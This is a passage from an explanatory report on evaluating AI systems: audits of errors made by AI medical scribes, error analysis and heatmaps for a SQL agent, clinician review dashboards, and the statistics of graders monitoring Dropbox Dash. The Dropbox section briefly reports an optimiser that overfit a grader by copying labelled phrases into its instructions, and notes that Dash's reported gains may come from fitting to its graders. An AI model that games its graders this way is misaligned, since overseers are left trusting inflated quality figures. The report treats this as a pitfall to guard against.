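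Clinicians seem to apply a standard closer to the lenient one. The physician among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and the independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. The clinicians also reviewed 13 candidates that the models had rated important but rejected. They judged all 13 to be real errors, without knowing which candidates the models had confirmed. The models rejected 1,697 such candidates in total and confirmed 618, so the strict count may leave out many errors that a doctor would want corrected.

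But the two clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. None of the items was a planted false alarm, so this test can't show whether they checked carefully or agreed with whatever they were shown.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

To check for false statements, a reviewer can take each sentence in the note and look for support. A recorded chest examination, for example, is suspect if the consultation took place by telephone. Omissions are harder to check because the reviewer has to recall or reread the consultation, decide which facts belong in the note, and then search the whole note for each one. If the note doesn't mention allergies, a doctor who reads it later can't tell whether the patient has none, nobody asked, or the scribe left the answer out.

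Omissions are harder to count than fabrications because the checker must judge what should have been in the note. In Fox and colleagues' study, the models confirmed 24.6% of candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. At the higher rate, the search for omissions would have produced about 316 errors instead of 78. The low confirmation rate helps explain why omissions made up only 23.1% of the errors in the study, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by people.

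Omissions are also hard to count because a fact missing from one section of a note may appear in another. A language model reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions and attributed 10 of the rejections to the fact being stated elsewhere in the note. An allergy mentioned only in the last paragraph is in the note, but a doctor who looks under "Allergies" before prescribing won't see it.

Automatic graders have particular trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and tested whether a grader scored the faulty note lower, which would happen half the time by chance. Eight grader designs succeeded in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Performance improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the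 more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, along with 6.2% of the complete ones.

Evidence on how well people catch omissions is mixed. *For the record*, a review of research on scribes by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. But Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

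Doctors notice some omissions. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, compared 248 drafts from a Melbourne hospital with the notes doctors filed. Of 1,143 changes, 872 were additions, and 83% of those contained information already in the transcript. The typical doctor added 50 words to a draft and deleted none. Some additions may have been a matter of taste, and nobody checked the final notes for facts the doctors had also missed.

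Unlike an outside auditor, these doctors had been in the room and could check the notes against their own memory. But memory fades, and using a scribe may weaken it. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, taking notes by hand helps clinicians reason and reflect, and some clinicians who use scribes report not recognising their own notes. A doctor who signs a day's notes in the evening may therefore miss more omissions than one who signs each note straight after the consultation, although none of these studies tested this.

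### What clinicians do with the drafts

Fox and colleagues counted errors in drafts but did not measure how many of those errors a clinician would catch before signing. Studies of scribes in use provide only indirect evidence on this.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians in California who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 of their own drafts. They reported omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%, and thought that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. If the other drafts were similar, the two-month pilot produced about 400 drafts with such an error. The survey defined an omission as something the physician would have included in their own note, so each physician applied their own standard. Fox and colleagues found omissions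 in a similar share of notes, 15.4%, but the two studies' methods were so different that the match could be a coincidence.

The scribe's vendor also supplied editing data for 960 notes, 14.9% of which physicians had left unchanged. The amount of editing doesn't prove how carefully physicians checked the notes. An unchanged draft may have needed no correction, since the physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed, and a doctor may edit heavily out of a preference for different wording. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, probably more because of their habits than the quality of their drafts.

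Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly. Most of these users relied on ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries rather than on AI scribes. They said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line, and nearly two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient. People who trusted the tools more tended to check less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). If errors are spread evenly and people find them only by reading line by line, a perfect reader who checked 70% of outputs would catch about 70% of the errors. The true catch rate is probably lower, because readers miss some errors and may overstate how much they check.

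A randomized trial has compared two scribes in practice, but it did not audit the notes. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or no scribe for two months. Compared with the no-scribe group, physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes, while those with DAX showed no significant change. Both scribe groups reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average scores of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, found no significant difference between these scores.

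Physicians can report only the inaccuracies they notice, so a scribe with subtle errors could score better than one with obvious errors. Time saved is also ambiguous, because physicians finish sooner both when drafts need less correction and when they read them less carefully.

Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories from the public. In several of the stories, patients found errors that a health professional had missed. One patient, who also worked in healthcare, spotted a wrong diagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo. Stanciuc describes other cases that Healthwatch collected, including a note with an instruction to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. People chose to send in their stories, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common such errors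 are. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if professionals clearly committed to checking the output.

### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016. The share of notes with at least one clinically significant error was 63.6% before human review and 7.8% after it. The doctors composed the notes themselves and speech recognition software typed them; no language model selected the content. O´Kane and colleagues cite this drop in a passage about AI-generated drafts, where it seems to show that clinicians' review works very well.

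Two people reviewed each note. A professional transcriptionist edited it first, and then the doctor read and signed it.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced 468 errors to 41, and the doctors then roughly halved the remainder. A clinic that gives a scribe's draft straight to the doctor has no transcriptionist, so the overall fall is a poor guide to how many errors its review will remove.

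The doctors' own catch rate, about half, is more relevant, but it may not apply to scribes either. The transcriptionists had probably removed the easiest errors, which would make the doctors' rate look low. On the other hand, speech recognition errors are often absurd. The software turned "serial high resolution anoscopy" into "cereal high resolution anoscopy", which any doctor would question. But "Thumb spica applied" is an ordinary sentence, and a doctor would have to remember the consultation to know that it is false.

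## A database-query agent: from reading traces to an error heatmap

An AI scribe writes one draft, which a clinician can compare with one conversation. An agent, by contrast, is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search program or a calendar. A mistake in any step can make the final answer wrong, so reviewers who want to fix the agent read its traces. A trace is the full record of one run, including the request, every intermediate step and the final output.

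The agent in this example answers questions about a company's data. It finds the right tables in a database, writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, runs the query and reports the result. Bryan Bischof led a team that built such an agent at Hex, which makes data-analysis software. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach engineers to test AI products, use Bischof's work as an example in hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*

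### One trace

Hex's *I'm sorry, but those are vanity evals* gives a simplified example of a query that failed. Here it is, slightly shortened, in a trace whose other steps are hypothetical:

| Step | What the trace records |
|---|---|
| Request | A manager asks for the average revenue from current customers. |
| Choose a tool | The agent chooses the database. |
| Find tables | A search program returns the table DIM_CUSTOMERS, which has the columns ARR (annual recurring revenue) and IS_CUSTOMER. |
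| Write the query | `select avg("arr") from DIM_CUSTOMERS where IS_CUSTOMER = true` |
| Run the query | The database returns an error: "arr" is an invalid identifier. |
| Answer | The agent replies that the database has no revenue figures. |

A manager who saw only the answer might believe it. The trace shows that the search program found the revenue column, but the agent then misspelled its name as lowercase "arr". The agent also put the name in quotation marks, which make names case-sensitive in this database.

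### Error analysis

Error analysis means reading traces, noting what went wrong and counting each kind of failure. Husain and Shankar describe the procedure in hamel.dev's *AI Evals*:

1. Collect about 100 traces from different users and tasks.
2. Read at least 30 without help from an AI, and write free notes on anything that makes the product less useful. Someone who knows the subject should do this.
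3. If a trace contains several failures, mark the first.
4. Group similar notes into categories. The resulting list is a failure taxonomy.
5. Count the failures in each category.
6. Continue until new traces neither add a category nor change an existing one.

How a team chooses traces affects which failures it finds. User complaints lead to failures that users noticed and reported. A program that flags suspicious traces mostly finds the problems it was built to detect. Husain and Shankar therefore keep some random traces in every batch. The team can estimate how common a failure is only from the random traces, because complaints overrepresent failures.

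The notes come before the categories because reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it. Husain and Shankar also advise reviewers to record problems that aren't the model's fault and to diagnose them later. If a shopping assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, the reviewer should note the missing link even if the assistant has no way to fetch it.

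Marking the first failure matters because one mistake can cause several others. Hex once found hundreds of test queries that used columns and even tables that didn't exist. Its engineers thought the model was hallucinating, so they added instructions in capital letters telling it never to make up tables. Such changes made the results worse half the time. Eventually someone noticed that the search program had failed to give the model any columns to choose from. A reviewer who marked the first failure in each trace would have pointed to the search program.

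The stopping rule works well for common failures but can miss rare ones. A category that occurs in 5% of traces has less than a 1% chance of being absent from 100 random traces, but one that occurs in 1% of traces has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰).

### Criteria drift

Reading traces also changes what reviewers count as a failure. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which Shankar co-wrote, calls this criteria drift. Nine practitioners graded the outputs of a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets, and used their grades to build automatic checks. As they graded, they redefined some criteria and added others, and several went back to change earlier grades. One participant found rules that the model's instructions had never mentioned, and another said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

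A reviewer who decides at trace 60 that a missing date range is a failure has to reread the first 59 traces, or that category of failure will look rarer than it is.

Standards can also keep changing for months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They included only models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rating both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. It rose by a similar amount among votes from the same internet address, so stricter newcomers can't explain the whole increase. Voters wrote their own questions, which may have become harder, but the rise persisted after Chen and colleagues controlled for several measures of difficulty.

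A team's reviewers may report more failures in June than in January even if the agent is no worse. Chen and colleagues removed most of the trend for each model by subtracting the trend for the other unchanged models. A team can do something similar by adding old traces to each new batch. If reviewers fail 10% of the old traces in January and 15% of the same traces in June, they have probably become stricter.

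The team would need a fair number of old traces, because experts' judgments also vary at random. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating both times. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant, so despite the paper's title, the researchers did not clearly become stricter or more lenient.

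### Building the heatmap

An error heatmap is a table of failure counts or rates, shaded by size. In the version Husain and Shankar recommend for agents, each row is the last step that succeeded and each column is the first step that failed. Their published example has 12 failures at running a query after writing it, and 2 at planning a calendar after choosing a tool.

The table below uses those two numbers, and the others are hypothetical. The agent receives 260 requests, of which 250 need the database and 10 need the calendar, and it always chooses the right tool. To keep the example small, the table leaves out the agent's search for database tables.

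| Last success ↓ / First failure → | Write query | Run query | Plan calendar | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose tool | 10 | – | 2 | – |
| Write query | – | 12 | – | – |
| Run query | – | – | – | 9 |
| Plan calendar | – | – | – | 0 |

The failed revenue query is one of the 12, because the agent produced a query and the database rejected it. But a reviewer who knows SQL might say the agent had already failed when it wrote "arr", and add the trace to the 10 instead. *Failure as a Process*, a study of coding agents, distinguishes between the decisive error, the first visible failure, and the point where the error becomes irreversible. In the revenue trace, the decisive error was writing the query and the first visible failure was running it. The error became irreversible only when the agent gave up, because until then it could have read the error message and tried again. Reviewers need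 to agree on which of these three points to use before they count failures.

The raw counts suggest that running queries is the agent's worst step and that the calendar hardly matters. But the agent ran 240 queries and planned only 10 calendars:

| Step | Failures | Attempts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write query | 10 | 250 | 4.0% |
| Run query | 12 | 240 | 5.0% |
| Answer after a query | 9 | 228 | 3.9% |
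| Plan calendar | 2 | 10 | 20.0% |
| Answer after planning | 0 | 8 | 0.0% |

The number of attempts falls along each route because a request that fails at one step never reaches the next. Calendar planning now appears to fail four times as often as running queries. But it was attempted only 10 times, so its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The team should read more calendar traces before rebuilding anything.

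The counts are still useful for deciding what to repair. A perfect fix for running queries would prevent up to 12 failed requests, and one for the calendar would prevent up to 2. If the company expects people to use the calendar much more next year, the 20% matters more.

A heatmap of steps is most useful when an agent can take different routes. Hex's query agent follows a single route, which Hex divides into seven checks. The first is whether the search found the necessary tables, and the last is whether the query returned the correct data. A query that fails one check can't pass the next, so each failure has only one possible row in the heatmap, and a list of failure counts for each check would contain the same information.

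In *Benchmarking AI Agents for Real Data Science*, an interview on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's newsletter, Bischof describes using a similar table to compare two versions of an agent. The table tracks how test cases move between stages from one version to the next. It can reveal losses that a total hides. If 20 tests start to pass and 8 others start to fail, the total shows only an improvement of 12.

Other heatmaps put the error category in the rows and the user group or topic in the columns. Suppose the finance team asked for 40 of the 240 queries, including 9 of the 12 that failed. Its failure rate would be 22.5%, compared with 1.5% for everyone else. The heatmap of steps would not show this difference because all 12 failures are in the same cell. That heatmap is still needed to see whether the finance queries failed when the agent wrote them or when the database ran them. The same notes are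 enough to make both heatmaps if each trace records who asked.

### The reviewer's screen

Reading traces takes much longer if reviewers have to hunt for the evidence. Anterior, an American company, built its own dashboard, Scalpel, for clinicians who check a language model's decisions on medical insurance. The model compares a patient's records with an insurer's guidelines, and either approves the treatment or passes the request to a clinician. *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale* (Lovejoy, 2025), a talk by a doctor who became an engineer at Anterior, shows the dashboard. The medical record and the guideline are on the right and the question under review is on the left, so the reviewer doesn't need to scroll.

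In Lovejoy's example, the model must determine whether a patient meets a guideline criterion: having had a brain scan "suspicious for multiple sclerosis". It finds a scan consistent with the disease and answers yes. But the patient already has a confirmed diagnosis, and doctors use "suspicious" only when the diagnosis is still uncertain, so Lovejoy counts the answer as wrong. The reviewer marks it incorrect and writes a short critique. Anterior then uses the critique and the original answer to generate a gold answer for future tests. This takes much less work than asking three people to judge each case, as the Los Angeles researchers did, but a mistake in the critique would end up in the gold answer.

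ZenML's *Building Custom AI Review Dashboards for Production LLM Monitoring* (2025), a second-hand summary of Anterior's account, adds details about how reviewers use the dashboard. They read the case summary, the question and the evidence before the model's answer. This order might reduce automation bias, since reviewers can form their own view first, but neither ZenML nor Lovejoy reports a test of it. Anterior added a sidebar of medical definitions after noticing that nurses kept opening other tabs to look up terms. Reviewers choose the type of failure from a menu and can suggest a new type in a text box if none fits.

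Lovejoy estimates that a clinician can do about 100 reviews a day. In an eight-hour day, that is less than five minutes each, not much more than the Los Angeles court's staff have for a debt case. At that speed, five clinicians could review half of 1,000 daily decisions, but reviewing half of 10,000 would take 50. Anterior therefore uses an automatic grader to estimate how likely each decision is to be right, and sends the doubtful ones to clinicians first. Clinicians should find more errors per hour this way. But the error rate in their queue will be higher than the overall rate, and they may never see wrong decisions that the grader rated as likely to be right.

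Anterior's results are the company's own claims. Lovejoy says that fewer than ten clinical experts review tens of thousands of cases and that the system reached an F1 score of nearly 96% (a combination of precision and recall) in a recent study. In another talk, *Make your LLM app a Domain Expert* (2025), Lovejoy reports that accuracy rose from about 95% to 99%. These figures describe the model's decisions and don't include a catch rate for the clinicians, so they can't show how well the dashboard helps them find mistakes.

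### Can other people or programs repeat the labels?

A heatmap is only as reliable as the labels behind it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently people label failures in systems of several agents working together. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. They developed a taxonomy of 14 failure types, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, and reported that three annotators who labelled 15 traces agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.88.

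However, the annotators worked in three rounds of five traces. Kappa was only 0.24 in the first round. They then discussed their disagreements, and rewrote, split and merged the definitions. On new traces, kappa was 0.92 in the second round and 0.84 in the third. The 0.88 is the average of those two rounds, so it appears to be based on ten traces rather than 15.

The annotators also spent about ten hours resolving disagreements, which newcomers given only the definitions would not have done. The result therefore shows that people can learn to label traces consistently, but that they may not do so at first. When Cemri and colleagues later applied the finished taxonomy to two systems they had not used to develop it, kappa was 0.79.

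Cemri and colleagues also had o1, an OpenAI model, label traces automatically. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.58, which rose to 0.77 when its instructions included examples of each failure. With those examples it was 94% accurate, but most of the 14 failure types are absent from any given trace, so accuracy can be high even when o1 misses failures. It found only 77% of the failures that people had marked. The test used the five traces from the third round, or 70 judgments if o1 considered every failure type in each. They then used o1 to label the rest of their collection of over 200 traces, so their published failure percentages depend partly on a grader they had tested on only those five.

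Newer tools are meant to find the failed step as well as name the failure. AgentRx, which Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduced in 2026, looks for the first error that the agent did not recover from. It turns the organisation's policies and the descriptions of the agent's tools into rules, such as "do not delete data without the user's confirmation". It checks each step against the relevant rules and gives the list of violations to a language model, which uses it to pick the critical step and one of nine failure categories.

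On 115 failed runs that people had annotated, AgentRx was 23.6 percentage points more accurate at locating the critical step than simpler methods that only prompted a language model, and 22.9 points more accurate at naming the cause. Microsoft's announcement does not give AgentRx's actual accuracy, which matters because an improvement from 20% to 44% would be much less useful to a reviewer than one from 70% to 94%.

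Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, automated the taxonomy too. A language model compares each wrong answer with a reference answer or other models' correct answers, when available, and writes a short label for the first major error. It then groups the labels into categories. This produced 17 categories from about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models. The second most common was leaving out something the task required, which human checkers of AI scribes' notes also often find. The method starts with answers that a benchmark has already marked wrong, so it helps sort known failures but not discover new ones.

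### Unnoticed failures and unknown causes

The heatmap includes only failures that someone notices. This is a serious problem for database queries, because a query can run without an error and still answer the wrong question. If the revenue query had used the right column name but IS_CUSTOMER also included people on free trials, the agent would have returned a plausible average that was too low. Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) manually checked 236 queries that had run successfully and found 153 failures to express the intended concept correctly. A team that counted a query as successful whenever it ran would have recorded none of these failures. To find them, a reviewer has to know what the company means by "customer" or compare the result with a gold answer.

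A heatmap also doesn't show causes. The 12 failures between writing and running a query could come from misspelled column names, an expired password or a database that was offline. When Hex replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 in its tests, the number of correct results rose from 54 to 93, but 31 more queries failed to run. The engineers knew from the count where to look, but they had to read the failed queries to discover that the new model often wrote column names in lowercase and in quotation marks. After they added one line to the model's instructions, 12 more tests returned the correct data, which supports their explanation for at least some of the failures.

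## Dropbox Dash: monitoring a live service with graders checked against people

A service in daily use produces far more traces than a team can read by hand, so the team misses any failures in the rest. Dash, an office assistant made by the file-storage company Dropbox, searches a company's documents, messages and meeting notes and answers questions about them. Dropbox has language models score a sample of Dash's answers and has people check the scores. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes this process, an example of continual validation, which means measuring a system's quality for as long as people use it.

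### From one request to an alert

Suppose a Dropbox employee asks Dash when the Lisbon office will open. An old plan gives the date as 3 May, but a later message moved the opening to 17 May. Dash finds only the plan and answers "3 May". The Lisbon office is hypothetical, but Dropbox's process would handle the request roughly like this:

1. Dash logs the request, the documents it retrieved and the answer.
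2. A program selects the request for a continuous sample of live traffic.
3. Simple automatic checks measure the response time and confirm that the answer cites a source.
4. An automatic grader compares the answer with the question and the retrieved documents. It scores accuracy, completeness and citations.
5. A dashboard combines the scores with others from the past hour, six hours and 24 hours.
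6. If a measure moves past a set threshold, engineers receive an alert and can go back to an earlier version.
7. Every few weeks, people label a sample of outputs. Dropbox compares their labels with the grader's scores and adjusts the grader where it departs from them.

The first six steps happen in near real time and show engineers response times, missing citations and the grader's scores. Engineers don't know how often the grader is wrong until people have labelled a sample, which can take weeks. The scoring runs alongside the request, so it doesn't delay the answer. But it can't stop a wrong answer from reaching the employee, so an alert helps only later users.

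The grader might well pass the Lisbon answer, because the plan supports it, but a person who found the later message would mark the answer wrong. In *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, Jumani and Meyerzon (2026) explain that Dropbox's labellers score each chat, write down their reasons and add failure codes, including "stale evidence". If the grader keeps giving high scores to answers based on outdated documents, engineers can change its instructions.

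Dropbox's dashboards track rolling medians, which are poor at detecting a small rise in failures. If 96 of 100 answers score 5 and four score 1, the median is 5, and it stays at 5 until about half the answers fail. The dashboards also show pass and fail rates, which would reveal the change much sooner.

Dropbox keeps a regression suite, a set of test requests rerun to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. About 150 of these requests run automatically whenever an engineer proposes a change, and the results arrive within ten minutes. Before each release, engineers also read the answers to 5–10% of the suite themselves. With a suite of 1,000 requests, that would be 50 to 100 test answers, regardless of how many live answers Dash gave that month.

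### Checking the grader

The grader for Dash's search results rates how relevant a document is to a query from 1 to 5. In *Engineering VP Josh Clemm on how we use knowledge graphs*, Clemm (2026) reports that the first version disagreed with engineers' labels 8% of the time. Dropbox reduced this by prompting the grader to explain its ratings, using a stronger model and letting the grader look up company terms. Clemm doubts that disagreement can reach zero, since people also disagree with one another.

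A grader that doesn't know a company's internal terms can misjudge a document. Meyerzon (2026), in *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*, gives the example of "diet sprite", which at Dropbox is an internal tool for managing staff performance. Meyerzon also says that people label only a limited set of Dropbox's own non-sensitive data and never see customers' data. This protects customers' privacy, but Dropbox can't use the labels to check how well the grader handles another company's jargon.

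A single disagreement figure is also not enough to judge a grader, for the same reason that overall accuracy is a poor guide to a reviewer. The grader's sensitivity (the share of wrong answers it flags) and false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers it flags) are more useful.

In their guide on hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples for each kind of failure. Engineers use some of them to improve the grader and keep the rest for a final test, which ideally includes 30 to 50 failures and as many passes. The test needs separate examples because a grader can become fitted to the ones used to improve it. Dropbox saw this when it used DSPy, a program that rewrites a grader's instructions to match human labels. Wang and Meyerzon (2026) report in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* that the program sometimes copied usernames and whole phrases from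 the labelled examples into the instructions, which improved the score on those examples but didn't help with new ones.

Dropbox then used its chat graders to improve Dash itself. DSPy proposed new instructions for the assistant, replayed old internal chats with them and kept changes that the graders scored well. Jumani and Meyerzon report 26% fewer incomplete answers after launch, but no separate human check of this figure. If the same graders measured the improvement, some of it could come from fitting Dash's instructions to the graders rather than from more complete answers.

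### Correcting the failure rate for the grader's mistakes

Suppose the grader flags 12% of live answers, and human labels show that it has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If *t* is the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity and *a* the false-alarm rate, the flagged share *p* is

*p* = *st* + *a*(1 − *t*)

The first term covers wrong answers that the grader flags, and the second covers correct answers that it flags by mistake. Solving for *t* gives

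*t* = (*p* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*) = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 9.3%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Here is what it implies for 10,000 answers:

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 747 | 186 | 933 |
| Correct answers | 453 | 8,614 | 9,067 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

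The true failure rate is lower than the share of answers flagged because the 453 false alarms outnumber the 186 missed failures. Of the flagged answers, 38% are fine.

The estimate of 9.3% is less certain than it looks, because the two error rates also come from a sample. If people labelled 50 wrong answers and the grader flagged 40, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 67% and 89%, which alone would put the failure rate between about 8% and 11%. If people labelled 100 correct answers and the grader flagged five, the false-alarm rate could be between 2% and 11%, which would put the failure rate between 1% and 13%. False alarms matter more because most answers are correct, so in this example a team with time for another 100 labels should use most of them on correct answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for dividing labels between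 the two groups to make the final interval as narrow as possible.

The correction can also fail. If the grader flagged only 4% of answers, the formula would give a failure rate of −1.3%. This could happen by chance or because the false-alarm rate had fallen since people last measured it. When the grader flags wrong answers hardly more often than correct ones, *s* − *a* is close to zero. Small changes in the data then cause large changes in the estimate, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns.

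A grader that flags nothing is worse still, because no formula can recover the true failure rate from a count of zero. People have to label some of the answers the grader passed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for a live service that carried out transactions. It flagged no failures in one batch, although it recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns that people had found.

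Even a well-measured grader may behave differently on new material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of comments from scientific peer review and used them to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. The paper lists as a limitation that the error rates must be the same in both sets. Dropbox would have to make the same assumption to apply error rates measured on its employees' chats to its customers' chats.

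People could instead label a random part of the live sample. Suppose they label 400 of the 10,000 answers and find 9% wrong, while the grader flags 13% of those 400 but only 12% of all 10,000. The 400 were apparently a little worse than average, so the simplest version of this method lowers the human figure by one point, to 8%. The grader's mistakes largely cancel out because the same grader scored both groups. But this method requires people to read live answers, which they aren't allowed to do for Dropbox's customers.

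### How many answers to check

Suppose people label 400 random answers from Dash and find 16 wrong, an error rate of 4%. The standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400), or about one percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 6.4%. If the next 400 answers contain 24 errors, or 6%, Dash may have got worse, or the increase may just be due to chance.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, a team needs this many answers in each period:

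*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.06 − 0.04)² ≈ 1,860

A sample of only 400 answers per period would detect the rise about one time in four. One person reviewing 1,860 answers at the 100 a day that Anterior's clinicians manage would need nearly four working weeks, so the result would not be ready until the month was over.

An automatic grader can score 1,860 answers quickly, but its mistakes make a change in Dash's error rate harder to detect. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would flag 8% of answers when the true error rate was 4%, and 9.5% when it was 6%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 5,570 answers per period. A program can easily grade that many, but the extra answers don't protect against changes in the grader. If its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 6.6%, the flagged share would also rise from 8% to 9.5%, even though Dash's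 true error rate was still 4%.

Short windows are suitable only for detecting large failures. If the dashboard received 100 scored answers an hour and the grader usually flagged 8%, an ordinary hour could have anywhere from 3 to 14 flags. An hourly figure would quickly show that the search program had stopped working, but not that errors had risen by half. If each of the 168 hours in a week had a 2.5% chance of a false alert, engineers would get about four a week and might start to ignore alerts. Husain and Shankar suggest investigating only when the lower end of the confidence interval crosses the threshold, which makes false alerts rarer.

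If people check 400 answers and find no errors, the 3/*n* rule puts the error rate below about 0.75%. When a grader checks the answers instead and flags none, the rule limits only the share of answers the grader would flag. The error rate could still be as high as 3.75% if the grader catches only a fifth of errors and raises no false alarms.

### Which answers to check

In a random sample, every answer is equally likely to be chosen, so the share of errors in the sample estimates the share in all answers. But a random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 2% of Dash's requests are in Portuguese, a sample of 400 will contain about eight of them.

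Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the requests into groups and sampling each group separately. A team might check 350 requests in other languages and 50 in Portuguese. Risk-targeted sampling instead picks answers that are more likely to be wrong. For Dash's search results, Meyerzon looks for cases where users clicked on documents that the grader had rated irrelevant, or kept skipping ones it had rated highly. People review these cases first and learn more from each label, because they spend less time confirming good results.

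A targeted sample overstates the error rate unless the team reweights it. Suppose Dash gives 10,000 answers, of which the grader considers 1,000 risky, and people check 200 from each group:

| Group | Answers | Checked | Wrong | Each checked answer represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 45 answers |
| Risky | 1,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 5 answers |

People found 64 errors in 400 answers, or 16%. This overstates the overall error rate because risky answers make up half the sample but only a tenth of all 10,000 answers. To correct for this, each ordinary answer in the sample is counted 45 times and each risky one 5 times. The 4 ordinary errors and 60 risky errors then give 4 × 45 + 60 × 5 = 480 estimated errors, or 4.8%. The four ordinary errors account for 180 of the 480, so finding one or two more would noticeably change the estimate. Reweighting could not have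 recovered those 180 if people had checked only risky answers.

Heavy users can also dominate a sample. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, studied Scout, a tool for searching patient records at Duke University's hospitals. The busiest fifth of users accounted for 59% of its tasks, so a random sample of tasks would mostly show how well Scout works for them. Someone who asks the same kind of question every day will tend to get the same kind of error, so 400 answers from 40 people contain less information than 400 answers from 400 people. The sample sizes above are minimums because they were calculated for independent answers.

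### Four kinds of drift

When the flagged share rises from 8% to 9.5%, engineers will probably suspect the model first. But the inputs, the grader or the standard may have changed instead, and each calls for a different test:

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Users ask harder questions | Compare the mix of requests, and the failure rate for each type |
| Model | An engineer edits Dash's instructions | Rerun a fixed gold set |
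| Grader | Dropbox switches to a cheaper grading model | Rescore old answers that already have human labels |
| Standard | Labellers start to reject answers without a date | Have people relabel old answers without seeing the earlier labels |

Changes in the inputs can raise the error rate even if the model has not got worse. Suppose Dash gets 2% of simple questions wrong and 12% of questions that require several documents. If the harder questions grow from 20% to 40% of requests, the overall error rate rises from 4% to 6%. Inputs can also change a great deal without causing any extra errors. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for a decline in performance.

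In this table, "model" means the whole system, including its search program and instructions. Kulkarni and colleagues were surprised by how many failures came from edited instructions rather than new models. Changing a single word could make citations much less accurate.

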